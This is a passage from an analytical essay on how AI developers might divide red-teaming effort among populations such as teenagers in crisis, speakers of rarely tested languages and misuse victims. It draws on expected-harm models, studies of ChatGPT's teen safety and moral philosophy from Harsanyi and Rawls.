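Some harms can be measured in money. Yu and colleagues estimated what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized chatbot company. They multiplied a failure rate of 0.6 per cent by the share of queries that try to get around safeguards (1 per cent), the share of violations that lead to legal action (0.2 per cent), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. This gives about $14,000 a year. If damages were at the high end of their range, about $2.9 million, the total would be more than 90 times as large. The result therefore depends more on the severity estimate than on any plausible change in the failure rate. It also covers only what the company would pay, so it is a poor guide to harms that never reach a court.

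Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that exact severity scores are often arbitrary. They cite evidence that curators of a public database of AI incidents gave the same incident different severity ratings, and that paid annotators disagreed over whether nearly identical tweets were hate speech or merely offensive. In their method, people only put harms in order instead of scoring them, and the researchers then measure how unevenly each kind of harm is spread over the ranks. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the researchers consider them the most urgent. They report that this result held up when they changed the order of the severity levels or added errors to the labels.

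Ranks are easier to agree on, but they can't settle the trade-off in the worked example. Almost everyone would rank a harmful reply to a suicidal user as worse than a wrong answer about cooking. The developer has to decide how many wrong answers about cooking would be equally bad, and a ranking doesn't contain that information. Global health researchers face the same problem and use disability-adjusted life years, which put death and illness on one scale.

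The worked example shows how much can depend on the answer. If each harm to a user in crisis had a severity of 3 units instead of 10, that row would have only 600 units and would drop from third place to last, behind speakers of a rarely tested language, even though the facts about the model and its users would be the same.

OpenAI sets stricter limits for users under 18 than for adults on subjects such as eating disorders, sexual content and emotional reliance, because teenagers may face distinct or greater risks there. In effect, these rules treat the same reply as more severe for a 15-year-old than for an adult, but they don't specify how much more severe.

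### Teenagers in crisis

The most detailed recent evidence on a vulnerable population comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a project of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT, about half before and half after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026. Psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical service. The testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

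ChatGPT offered some resource in 77 per cent of the 201 cases before the launch and 74 per cent afterwards. In the later round it offered none in about 52 cases, and fell well short of the institute's threshold of 95 per cent. The three-point drop is about six prompts and could be chance. The drop in hotlines was larger and varied greatly by topic.

| Topic of the prompt | Replies that named a hotline, before launch | After launch |
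|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

Each topic covers only part of the 201 prompts, so the percentages for single topics come from small samples. Responses without a hotline can also be good. After the launch, ChatGPT still offered some resource for 83 per cent of the eating disorder prompts, and it urged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult in 94 per cent of all 201 prompts, up from 87. The institute's clinicians judged much of what ChatGPT wrote to be sound. Even so, a teenager who mentions suicide is much more likely to get a hotline number than one who describes hearing voices. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) had already found that leading chatbots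 were getting better with explicit suicide and self-harm content but could not safely handle the full range of mental health conditions.

ChatGPT did not directly assist suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in these tests, so counting refusals would have revealed almost no problems. Its failures were omissions, which the testers found only because clinicians had written beforehand what a good reply should contain.

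OpenAI's system can also alert a parent when it detects a crisis on a teenager's linked account. The testers opened more than a dozen new linked accounts, wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour, and received no alerts. On an account with weeks of such conversations, they received two alerts over 450 prompts, 251 of which called for a crisis resource. One alert can cover a whole conversation, so these figures don't show how many alerts were missed, and the new accounts are better evidence that the system fails to alert parents.

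OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its way of linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and later added this to its help pages. That may explain some of the missing alerts, but the institute found that several of its test accounts had been linked for longer than three hours. In its separate tests of therapy apps for teenagers, the same kind of disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. However, Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) rated one of the most popular such apps an unacceptable risk after more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps.

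In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, which weakens the comparison of ChatGPT before and after the launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the second round. The institute tested only from the San Francisco area and didn't measure how well its raters agreed. It reports that some of its money comes from companies whose products it evaluates, but that it keeps editorial control.

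OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas for under-18s, don't contradict these findings. OpenAI scored whether replies to hard cases stayed within its rules, while the institute scored whether the product pointed a teenager towards help, and a model can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

Yu and colleagues tested models' replies to teenagers' mental health problems and also estimated exposure. They started with a survey finding that 5.4 million American teenagers have used generative AI for mental health advice. They combined this with an assumed number of conversations per month, each company's share of users, how common and severe each problem is, and how far each model's replies fell short of good practice.

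For suicide attempts that result in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies in 12.5 per cent of cases. But the estimated potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as large, even though Claude's replies fell further short per conversation, because 59 per cent of the teenagers use ChatGPT and only 3 per cent use Claude. Anthropic requires its users to be adults, and a developer that estimated exposure from such a rule would count no teenagers at all.

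These estimates are rough because the number of conversations is an assumption and a language model graded the replies. On a sample of 30, the model agreed with a human expert 77 per cent of the time. They mostly disagreed when the expert saw a meaning that the teenager hadn't put into words. The grader was therefore least reliable in the most important cases, because people in crisis often hint at what they mean.

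Neither study sent the same prompts from adult accounts, so the studies show serious gaps in protection for teenagers in crisis but not how much worse it is than protection for adults in crisis. The clearest measured differences are between explicit and less explicit distress, and between single messages and long conversations. Among users in crisis, those who describe their trouble indirectly or over many messages probably have the least protection.

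### Rarely tested languages

The evidence is thinnest for the second row of the worked example. Microsoft tested whether English safety training carries over to other languages, but only in widely used ones. The experiment on African-American English didn't test whether safeguards fail more often when someone writes in that dialect. The two studies of teenagers concern the United States, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic breaks down its crisis figures by language.

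Some protections do reach many countries. The clinicians who advised OpenAI belong to a network whose members have practised in 60 countries, and Anthropic can show users in crisis a banner with local helpline details in more than 170. But the banner appears only after a classifier, a small model that scans the conversation, detects the crisis. If the classifier works poorly in Amharic, an Amharic speaker in Ethiopia may not be shown a helpline.

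A developer could measure this gap by having clinicians who speak Amharic translate the institute's 201 prompts and grade the replies by the same criteria. If the English replies included a crisis resource 74 per cent of the time, 201 prompts would usually be enough to detect a gap of about 13 percentage points or more. The test would measure the failure rate, which is now a guess, but not how many Amharic speakers are in crisis. The need is growing, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that use is rising across regions and languages.

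### When low exposure is misleading

A population may appear to have little exposure because the detector used to measure it works poorly for that population. Suppose English and Amharic each have a million users, 1,500 of whom are in crisis. If the detector recognises 80 per cent of the cases in English and 20 per cent in Amharic, it will find 1,200 English speakers and 300 Amharic speakers, leaving false alarms aside. A manager who trusts these counts will conclude that the need is four times as great in English. If a helpline is shown only to users the detector flags, the 1,200 Amharic speakers missing from the count won't see it either, compared with 300 English speakers.

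Minors can be hidden in the data in the same way. ChatGPT is supposed to move users to the teenage version when their behaviour suggests that they are under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested this with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, the testers wrote about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts. Teenagers who claim to be adults when they sign up are therefore likely to be counted as adults, so the data understate the number of minors and these teenagers miss the protections meant for them.

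Human review and user feedback fill only some of these gaps. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. Users may not recognise the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions, so a developer who relied on complaints would find few signs of trouble in those conversations. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* announced $2 million for research that includes shared tools to measure the risks to children. This research could eventually give outsiders something better than company estimates.

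Even an accurate measurement of low exposure can mislead, because people avoid a system that serves them badly. Someone who gets poor answers in Amharic may switch to English or give up. Suppose that testing halves the failure rate for the million speakers in the worked example, and that the better answers attract another million. The harm per million people falls from 1,000 units to 500, but the total stays at 1,000. A developer who looked only at the total would conclude that the work achieved nothing, although each of the original speakers is now half as likely to be harmed.

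## Should testing go where it prevents the most expected harm?

Once a developer has estimated how much harm each population faces, the simplest rule is to divide the budget so that the least total harm remains. In the worked example, this means dividing 400 days into four allocations that minimize the combined residual harm.

### Finding the best division

The developer can find this division by comparing each pair's marginal return, which is the harm that one more tester-day would prevent. If another day would prevent 20 units of harm to general adults but only 12 units of harm from misuse, moving a day from misuse to general adults lowers total harm by about 8 units. Each move narrows the gap, because the marginal return falls for the pair that gains days and rises for the pair that loses them. When no move would lower the total further, all the pairs that receive days have the same marginal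 return. A pair receives no days if its first day would prevent less harm than that.

Operations researchers solved this kind of problem decades ago. Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, showed how to divide limited effort between two related tasks. Search theory applies the idea to an object that could be in several places. The usual assumption is that each further hour in the right place has the same chance of finding the object, if earlier hours have missed it. The formula in the worked example makes the same assumption about faults, with each day removing about 1 per cent of the remaining harm. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, noted that this assumption is fairly realistic in many military settings but has definite drawbacks in others, and derived a general condition for the best division that doesn't depend on it.

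With the exponential formula, the marginal return is easy to write down:

marginal return = (starting harm / 100) × exp(−days/100) = residual harm / 100

Equal marginal returns therefore mean equal residual harm in every pair that receives days. If general adults, users in crisis and misuse share the 400 days, each ends up with the same residual harm R:

R = (10,000 × 2,000 × 4,000)^(1/3) × exp(−400/300) ≈ 1,136 units

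days for a pair = 100 × ln(starting harm / R)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. General adults get about 218 days, misuse 126 and users in crisis 57 (these add up to 401 because of rounding). One more day on any of these three would prevent about 11.4 units of harm. A first day for speakers of the rarely tested language would prevent only 10, so they get none. If the formula included them, it would give them about minus 10 days.

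| How the developer divides 400 days | General adults | Rarely tested language | Users in crisis | Misuse | Harm left (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6,254 |
| By population | 199 | 2 | 0.4 | 199 | 4,890 |
| By starting harm | 235 | 24 | 47 | 94 | 4,551 |
| By equal marginal returns | 218 | 0 | 57 | 126 | 4,407 |

Dividing the testing budget by population goes wrong because the number of people is only one part of expected harm. Users in crisis get less than half a day of testing, although they suffer twice as much total harm as the language group, which is five times as large.

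Dividing the days in proportion to starting harm comes much closer to the best division, but it ignores diminishing returns. General adults have ten times as much starting harm as the language group, so their first day of testing prevents ten times as much. But after 235 days, another day for them would prevent only 9.5 units, while another day on misuse would still prevent 15.6. In the best division, the number of days grows with the logarithm of the starting harm. Each doubling adds about 69 days, so misuse (4,000 units) gets about 69 more days than users in crisis (2,000 units).

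A developer who started with no budget and added one day at a time would spend the first 92 days on general adults alone. After that, some days would go to misuse, and from about day 230, some would also go to users in crisis. The language group would get its first day when the budget reached about 438 days, only a tenth more than the developer has.

### When testing is cheaper, or harder

All this assumes that testing works equally fast everywhere. Search theorists drop that assumption by giving each place its own detectability, as *Search Problem with Nested Constraints of Search Effort* does. In the worked example, this would mean replacing the 100 in the formula with a different number of days for each pair.

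Suppose testing in the rarely tested language works twice as fast, so that 50 days achieve what 100 days achieve elsewhere. The first day then prevents about 20 units of harm. The language group gets 24 days, which cut its harm from 1,000 to 616 units, and the total for all four pairs falls to 4,310. If testing works five times as fast, the group gets 28 days, just four more, but its harm falls to 249 units. Testing in the language would need to be only about 14 per cent faster than elsewhere for the group to get its first day. Halving the price of a tester-day has the same effect as doubling the speed of testing.

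There is reason to expect such an advantage in a language that nobody has tested, because the easy faults have not yet been found and the developer can translate tests it already owns. But it may first have to spend days finding and briefing people who speak the language. Suppose the first 10 days produce nothing and testing then works five times as fast as elsewhere. A manager who looked only at the next day would never start, even though including the group would still cut the total to about 4,110 units. When testing needs setup time, the developer therefore has to compare whole plans instead of single days.

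The same logic can mean less testing for people whose problems are hard to fix. If testing for users in crisis works half as fast, perhaps because each reply needs a clinician's judgement, their share drops from 57 days to 12, even though they are in as much danger as before. Nearly all the harm to them would remain.

### The case for minimising the total

The main attraction of the rule is that it counts everyone equally. Harm to an Amharic speaker matters as much as the same harm to an English speaker, and harm to a stranger in a faked picture matters as much as the same harm to a paying customer.

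Minimising total expected harm also minimises the average per person. If the four populations in the example don't overlap, they contain 201.2 million people. Someone who had an equal chance of being any of these people, and cared only about their own expected harm, would choose the expected-harm rule. They would face about 22 units of expected harm per million people under that rule, compared with about 31 under equal division.

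Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a similar rule for research. They compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm from AI they can be expected to prevent, the second considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They argue that the first will prevent more harm because the others rule out some useful projects in advance. That conclusion is close to true by definition if the community can estimate the benefits reasonably well. They offer no such estimates, so their argument supports the goal of preventing the most expected harm more strongly than it supports any particular ranking of projects.

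They also point out that different harms can share a cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. A fix aimed at one may then reduce the other, so a developer should count both benefits when calculating the return on a tester-day.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

A deeper question is why harms to different people should be added up at all. The economist John Harsanyi gave an influential answer. The aggregation theorem, which Harsanyi (1955) published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, concerns prospects, meaning choices whose outcomes are uncertain. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three premises for a fixed population:

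1. The ranking of prospects from better to worse overall obeys expected utility theory. Each outcome has a number, called its utility, and the value of a prospect is the average of these numbers weighted by probability.
2. The ranking of prospects from better to worse for each person obeys the same theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle ("ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows the outcome).

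The conclusion is that we can choose a utility scale for each person so that the overall value of any prospect equals the sum of everyone's expected utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with very little mathematics. Its central step also works for harms. Suppose a coin toss decides what happens to two users, Ana and Ben. In one prospect, heads harms both and tails harms neither. In the other, heads harms only Ana and tails harms only Ben. Ana has a 50 per cent chance of harm either way, and so does Ben. The prospects are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. Expected utility theory then gives:

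½ × harm(both) + ½ × harm(neither) = ½ × harm(Ana only) + ½ × harm(Ben only)

If harming neither Ana nor Ben counts as zero, the harm of hurting both is the sum of the harms of hurting each. The theorem alone allows Ana's harm to weigh more than Ben's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk rule this out by adding a principle of impartiality, under which the outcome would be neither better nor worse if Ana and Ben swapped levels of well-being and nothing else changed.

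The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem may not measure well-being. They come from how good different gambles are for a person, and each extra unit of well-being could add less utility than the one before. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with none have about 3.2. Adding up utilities would favour the equal outcome, although total well-being is the same. Ranking outcomes this way is prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

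Greaves replies that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another, so Harsanyi could choose a scale based on gambles without departing from an older, more exact meaning. On this view, the dispute between Harsanyi and Sen is about words. Greaves seems right about the history, but a developer still has to decide what its severity units measure.

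The theorem suggests that developers could set severity weights by asking people to choose between gambles. In the worked example, a harm to a user in crisis has a severity of 10 units and a piece of wrong everyday advice has a severity of 0.1. If severity reflects people's choices between gambles, getting the wrong advice for certain is exactly as bad for a person as a one-in-a-hundred chance of the crisis harm. If most people would much rather accept the wrong advice than take that chance, the ratio of 100 is too low. Their answers would give developers better grounds for the weights than the developers' own impressions.

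Critics also reject some of the premises. Someone who values equality may prefer the coin toss that harms both Ana and Ben or neither to the one that harms exactly one of them, because the second is certain to leave them unequal. That person would deny that the two tosses are equally good overall, even though neither Ana nor Ben has any reason to prefer one.

People also disagree about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) stress that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't extend well to the framework economists usually use, in which probabilities are personal judgements. Two groups might both welcome a new model because each wrongly believes that its faults will harm the other, and their agreement would be a poor reason to release it. In red teaming, nearly every probability is a judgement, so Harsanyi's argument is much weaker for risks on which experts disagree widely than for those where everyone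 can accept the same estimates.

### When a small group gets nothing

The division that prevents the most expected harm gives no testing days to speakers of the rarely tested language. Before testing, they suffer ten times as much harm per million people as general adults (1,000 units against 100). Afterwards they suffer 88 times as much, because the figure for general adults has dropped to 11.4. The developer spends 218 days on people who were already safer, which makes it hard to tell these speakers that they count equally.

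A defender of the rule can answer that the language group did count equally, since a day of testing for them would have prevented 10 units of harm and a day elsewhere prevented more. The group may also benefit from work on other groups. If repairs for general adults work a quarter as well in the other language, the 218 days spent on general adults will have the same effect as 54 days spent on the language group, and will cut its harm to about 580 units. But Bullwinkel and colleagues left open whether safety training carries over to such languages.

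The result also depends on how the developer defines a population. Suppose ten rarely tested languages, each with a million speakers, have the same faults, and one set of repairs fixes them all. Together they have 10,000 units of harm, as much as general adults, and would get 163 days of testing instead of none. If general adults were 100 groups of a million people, and each group's faults needed separate repairs, each group would have only 100 units of harm and none would get any. Before deciding a group is too small to test, a developer should find out who else would benefit from the same repairs.

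In this example, overriding the rule to give the language group 20 days, and dividing the other 380 as well as possible, would leave 4,461 units of expected harm instead of 4,407, an increase of about 1 per cent. Someone who thinks the worst-protected people have a special claim could easily accept that increase.

### When slight harms outweigh grave ones

In the example, general adults suffer 100,000 slight harms a year from bad everyday advice, while users in crisis suffer 200 grave harms. The best division prevents about 89,000 of the slight harms and 86 of the grave ones. Moving one more day of testing to users in crisis would prevent about one more grave harm but allow about 114 more slight ones. A person who believes that no number of slight harms can outweigh a suicide will find it offensive not to move that day.

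One reply is that people make such exchanges in their own lives, as when they accept a tiny risk of death to drive to a shop for something they could do without. If every adult faced both the everyday harm and the crisis, each might reasonably choose the division that lowers their own expected harm. The reply is weaker when the risks fall on different people. Someone who is suicidal gains almost nothing from better cooking advice, and never agreed to bear a larger risk so that others could have it. Harsanyi's theorem still justifies the exchange, but only with the added principle of impartiality, which the objector may not accept in this form.

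Another reply is to keep the rule and increase the severity of the grave harm. That can change the result completely:

| Severity of one harm to a user in crisis (units) | General adults | Rarely tested language | Users in crisis | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 241 days | 10 days | 0 days | 149 days |
| 10 | 218 days | 0 days | 57 days | 126 days |
| 100 | 141 days | 0 days | 210 days | 49 days |

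### When the inputs are guesses

The table also shows that users in crisis get either nothing or more than half the budget, depending on a guess about severity, which nobody has measured. A critic may reasonably ask whether the calculation adds anything to the opinion of whoever made that guess.

Small errors often do little damage, since dividing the budget according to starting harm leaves only 3 per cent more harm than the best division. Tenfold errors in estimating severity are serious, and underestimates are worse than overestimates. If a developer plans for a severity of 10 and the true figure is 100, the plan leaves 75 per cent more harm than the best one would have. If the true figure is 1, the plan leaves only 17 per cent more. This is a reason for a developer who is unsure how severe a harm is to lean towards the higher figure.

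A team that rejects the calculation but gives users in crisis 20 days of testing has still guessed how much harm to them matters, even if nobody has written the guess down. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives the best argument for writing it down, which is that when experts publish specific numbers, others can find exactly where they disagree.

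### Putting numbers on misuse

Researchers have gone furthest in replacing guesses with estimates for misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates the yearly harm from a kind of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. It estimates each factor without AI and then with it, and the difference in yearly harm is what AI adds. The researchers tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of twelve probabilities in a draft. The reviewer challenged all three, which is mildly reassuring, although the test involved only one person.

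The cybersecurity study applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. Nine human experts supplied figures for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts.

For the ransomware scenario, which has estimates from both human and simulated experts, the two groups could differ more than tenfold on how much AI increases the total risk. They largely agreed on the probabilities, but the simulated experts gave much lower figures, sometimes 70 per cent lower, for quantities such as the number of attackers. These gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied. If three factors are each half as large, for example, their product is an eighth as large. Murray and colleagues advise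 against using their exact numbers for decisions, and a developer dividing a budget should follow that advice, because a tenfold change in the misuse row would reorder the whole table.

Limits can also be set on expected harm. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one catastrophe in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. AI developers usually base their limits on a model's abilities instead. One framework, for example, sets a limit at a model that is "effective at real-world cyberoffense operations". Stelling and colleagues scored that framework zero on whether it expresses risk tolerance as probability times severity, because it gives no probabilities.

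Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put dollar values on such descriptions. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 would add about $68 billion a year. They compare this with $1 billion, the damage at which California's SB 53 counts a single incident as catastrophic. To stay below that benchmark, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows.

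Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, and the comparison is between a yearly total and a limit for a single incident. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders, who are probably strongest against the common, low-skill attacks that account for $50 billion of the total. But if better defences prevented all of those attacks and cybercrime cost only $100 billion a year, the total would still be about $3.7 billion. The broad conclusion about public access is therefore more reliable than the headline figure, though it still depends on the assumed effect of AI on skilled attackers. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed limit on a model's capabilities instead of money, and would trigger stronger safeguards when a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview did in six of ten attempts.

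These models estimate how much harm misuse causes, but not how much of it a tester-day would prevent, which is essential for dividing a red-teaming budget. Murray and colleagues consider red teaming as a source of evidence for their estimates, but use benchmarks because red teaming is expensive and its results soon go out of date. Even a harm of $68 billion would not justify devoting every tester-day to misuse if restricting access would reduce that harm more cheaply.

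### A tiny chance of a vast harm

The hardest cases for the expected-harm rule are catastrophes that have never happened. Take the fifth pair from the discussion of crowding out, a catastrophe that would cause 100 million units of harm. That is as much as ten million harms to users in crisis. If testing reduces it as quickly as the other harms, the best division depends on its yearly probability as follows:

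| Yearly probability | Expected harm (units) | Catastrophe | General adults | Misuse | Users in crisis | Rarely tested language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0 days | 218 days | 126 days | 57 days | 0 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 163 days | 163 days | 72 days | 2 days | 0 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 315 days | 85 days | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 400 days | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |

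Only the product of probability and harm matters. If the catastrophe were a hundred times as bad, a probability of one in ten thousand would be enough for it to take all 400 days. A large enough harm will produce the same result however small the probability is.

How much of the budget such a risk should get depends on its tractability, meaning how far effort can reduce it, and a few hundred days of testing may not reduce it much. Suppose the expected harm is a million units, but testing works a hundred times more slowly than elsewhere, so that the whole budget would remove only 4 per cent of the risk. The catastrophe should still get 396 of the 400 days, because 4 per cent of a million units is about 40,000, more than twice the harm in all the other rows together. If testing works a thousand times more slowly and the whole budget would remove only 0.4 per cent, the catastrophe should get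 nothing. To choose between these allocations, the developer would have to know whether its testing lowers a probability of one in 10,000 to 0.96 in 10,000 or only to 0.996 in 10,000, which no experiment could determine.

The problem also remains when the developer is unsure about the probability. A developer might be 90 per cent confident that the probability is one in a million, but think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is one in a thousand. The average is about one in ten thousand, so the catastrophe gets 163 days even though the developer thinks it should probably get none. A few very high estimates had a similar effect in the ransomware study, where they pulled the human experts' average for the total risk above the middle half of their estimates.

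Researchers can't yet give even a rough estimate of the expected harm from biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. They found too little evidence to calculate expected harm this way, partly because most tests measure what a model knows, while the later stages depend on hands-on skill and overcoming physical obstacles. They suggest that help with the early stages may not raise the overall chance of success much while the later ones remain very difficult. That is right in absolute terms, but doubling the chance of success at any one stage doubles the expected harm, however small the overall chance is. The difficulty of the later stages is therefore not enough to determine how much testing the risk deserves.

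In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem, which is that analysts can't assign a probability to an event nobody has thought of. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government has used a similar method, asking insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, with the street corner and wind direction specified. Carpenter and colleagues argue that detailed stories can also reduce exaggerated fears, because an implausible story looks less likely once someone has to spell out every step. They support the proposal with a mathematical model, not a trial, and acknowledge that the proposal can't remove the deepest uncertainty.

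Another option is to put a ceiling on how bad an outcome can be. Harsanyi's theorem allows this. Nebel noted in an online comment that examples in which one enormous utility outweighs everything else depend on utilities having no upper limit, which Harsanyi's premises don't guarantee. If the ceiling in the worked example were 100 million units, any catastrophe with a yearly probability below about one in 88,000 would get no testing days. The ceiling keeps ever smaller probabilities from taking over the budget, but it is one more number the developer has to choose, and anyone who thinks human extinction is far worse than ten million grave harms will want it much higher.

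Harding and Kirk-Giannini would give catastrophic risks no automatic priority and would judge each project by how much harm it can prevent. They suspect that work on catastrophes won't be the better investment. The calculations above don't settle whether they are right, because the answer depends on differences in probability and tractability that nobody can measure.

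## Should the worst-protected people come first?

Minimising total harm gives speakers of the rarely tested language no testing days and users in crisis only 57 of the 400. A developer who finds this unfair could start with the people in most danger instead. Public health officials face the same choice, which *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) describes as a tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk.

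### What Rawls used maximin for

Maximin is the rule of making the worst-off person or group as well off as possible. The philosopher John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the institutions of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. He argued that they would agree to judge economic arrangements by how well the worst-off group does, which he called the difference principle.

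Rawls meant the principle for the basic structure of a society, such as its legal and economic system, and only alongside equal liberties and equality of opportunity. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also distinguished this standard of fairness from the maximin rule for decisions under uncertainty, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Rawls considered the decision rule irrational in general but sensible behind the veil of ignorance. People there have no evidence about their chances of ending up rich or poor, and a utilitarian society might leave some of them with unacceptably little freedom or wealth.

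Neither condition clearly holds for a testing budget. A developer has at least rough probabilities, and most of the harm in the worked example is bad advice that people can live with. A company's testing plan also isn't part of the basic structure of society, so a developer could accept everything Rawls wrote about justice and still minimise total harm. Anyone who applies maximin to red teaming needs a separate argument for it, and must first decide who counts as the worst off.

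### The largest total or the highest individual risk?

One way to define the worst-protected group is as the group with the most total harm. The developer would then always work on the row of the table that currently has the most harm. In the worked example, the next day of red-teaming also prevents the most harm in that row, so this rule gives the division that minimises total harm.

The two rules give different allocations when testing speeds differ. If testing for users in crisis works half as fast, minimising total harm cuts their share from 57 days to 12, but reducing the largest row raises it to 85.

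Comparing group totals also treats 100 million people who each face a slight risk as worse off than 200,000 people who each face a hundred times that risk. Most people who want to help the worst off first probably mean the individuals in greatest danger.

On that understanding, the developer lowers the highest expected harm that any one person faces. Users in crisis start at 10,000 units per million people, and speakers of the rarely tested language come next at 1,000. The first 230 days go to users in crisis alone and bring their expected harm down to 1,000. The two groups then split the remaining 170 days equally, so users in crisis get about 315 days in total and the language group gets about 85.

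If the most endangered individuals come first, the highest individual risk is about 428 units per million people, compared with about 5,680 under the expected-harm rule. But total harm is about 14,500 units instead of 4,410, because testing does not reduce the harm to general adults or third parties. Compared with the expected-harm rule, this approach prevents about 105 more grave harms to users in crisis and about 5,700 more slight harms to speakers of the rarely tested language, but it allows about 89,000 more slight harms to general adults and 2,860 more units of harm from misuse. General adults would get no testing until the budget reached about 690 days.

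### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up expected harms, thought that results like this one ruled out maximin. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) first considers maximin as a decision rule. In its example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the person to refuse it, however unlikely a crash is. Following the rule in effect means acting as though the worst outcome were nearly certain.

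Another of Harsanyi's examples is closer to a testing budget. A doctor has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy and would recover completely. The other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi argues that under the difference principle the doctor should treat the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the drug would do the other patient far more good. By the same reasoning, the smallest benefit to the worst-off person would override the most important interests of everyone else.

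The worked example has this problem too. By the end of the plan, one more day on users in crisis prevents about 0.86 units of harm, while a first day on general adults would prevent about 100. A developer who follows maximin must still spend the day on users in crisis. This would be true even if there were ten billion general adults, as long as each still faced the same small risk.

One of Rawls's replies was that denying help to the worst off because others would gain more treats them as a mere means to other people's ends. Harsanyi finds this a forced reading of Kant, since the person who goes without the antibiotic only misses out on a resource, and nobody has used their body or abilities. He adds that the argument would apply more strongly to someone whose vital need comes second to another person's trivial one.

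Rawls also answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for social institutions and not for how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi replied that a whole country can face the doctor's choice when it decides which of several hundred thousand patients should get scarce medical care, and asked what number of people could mark the boundary. Harsanyi is right that size alone can't matter. Rawls could still say that the kind of decision matters, but this doesn't help a developer, because dividing a testing budget is much more like handing out a scarce drug than like writing a constitution, even if the budget may affect 200 million people.

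#### Leximin and basic interests

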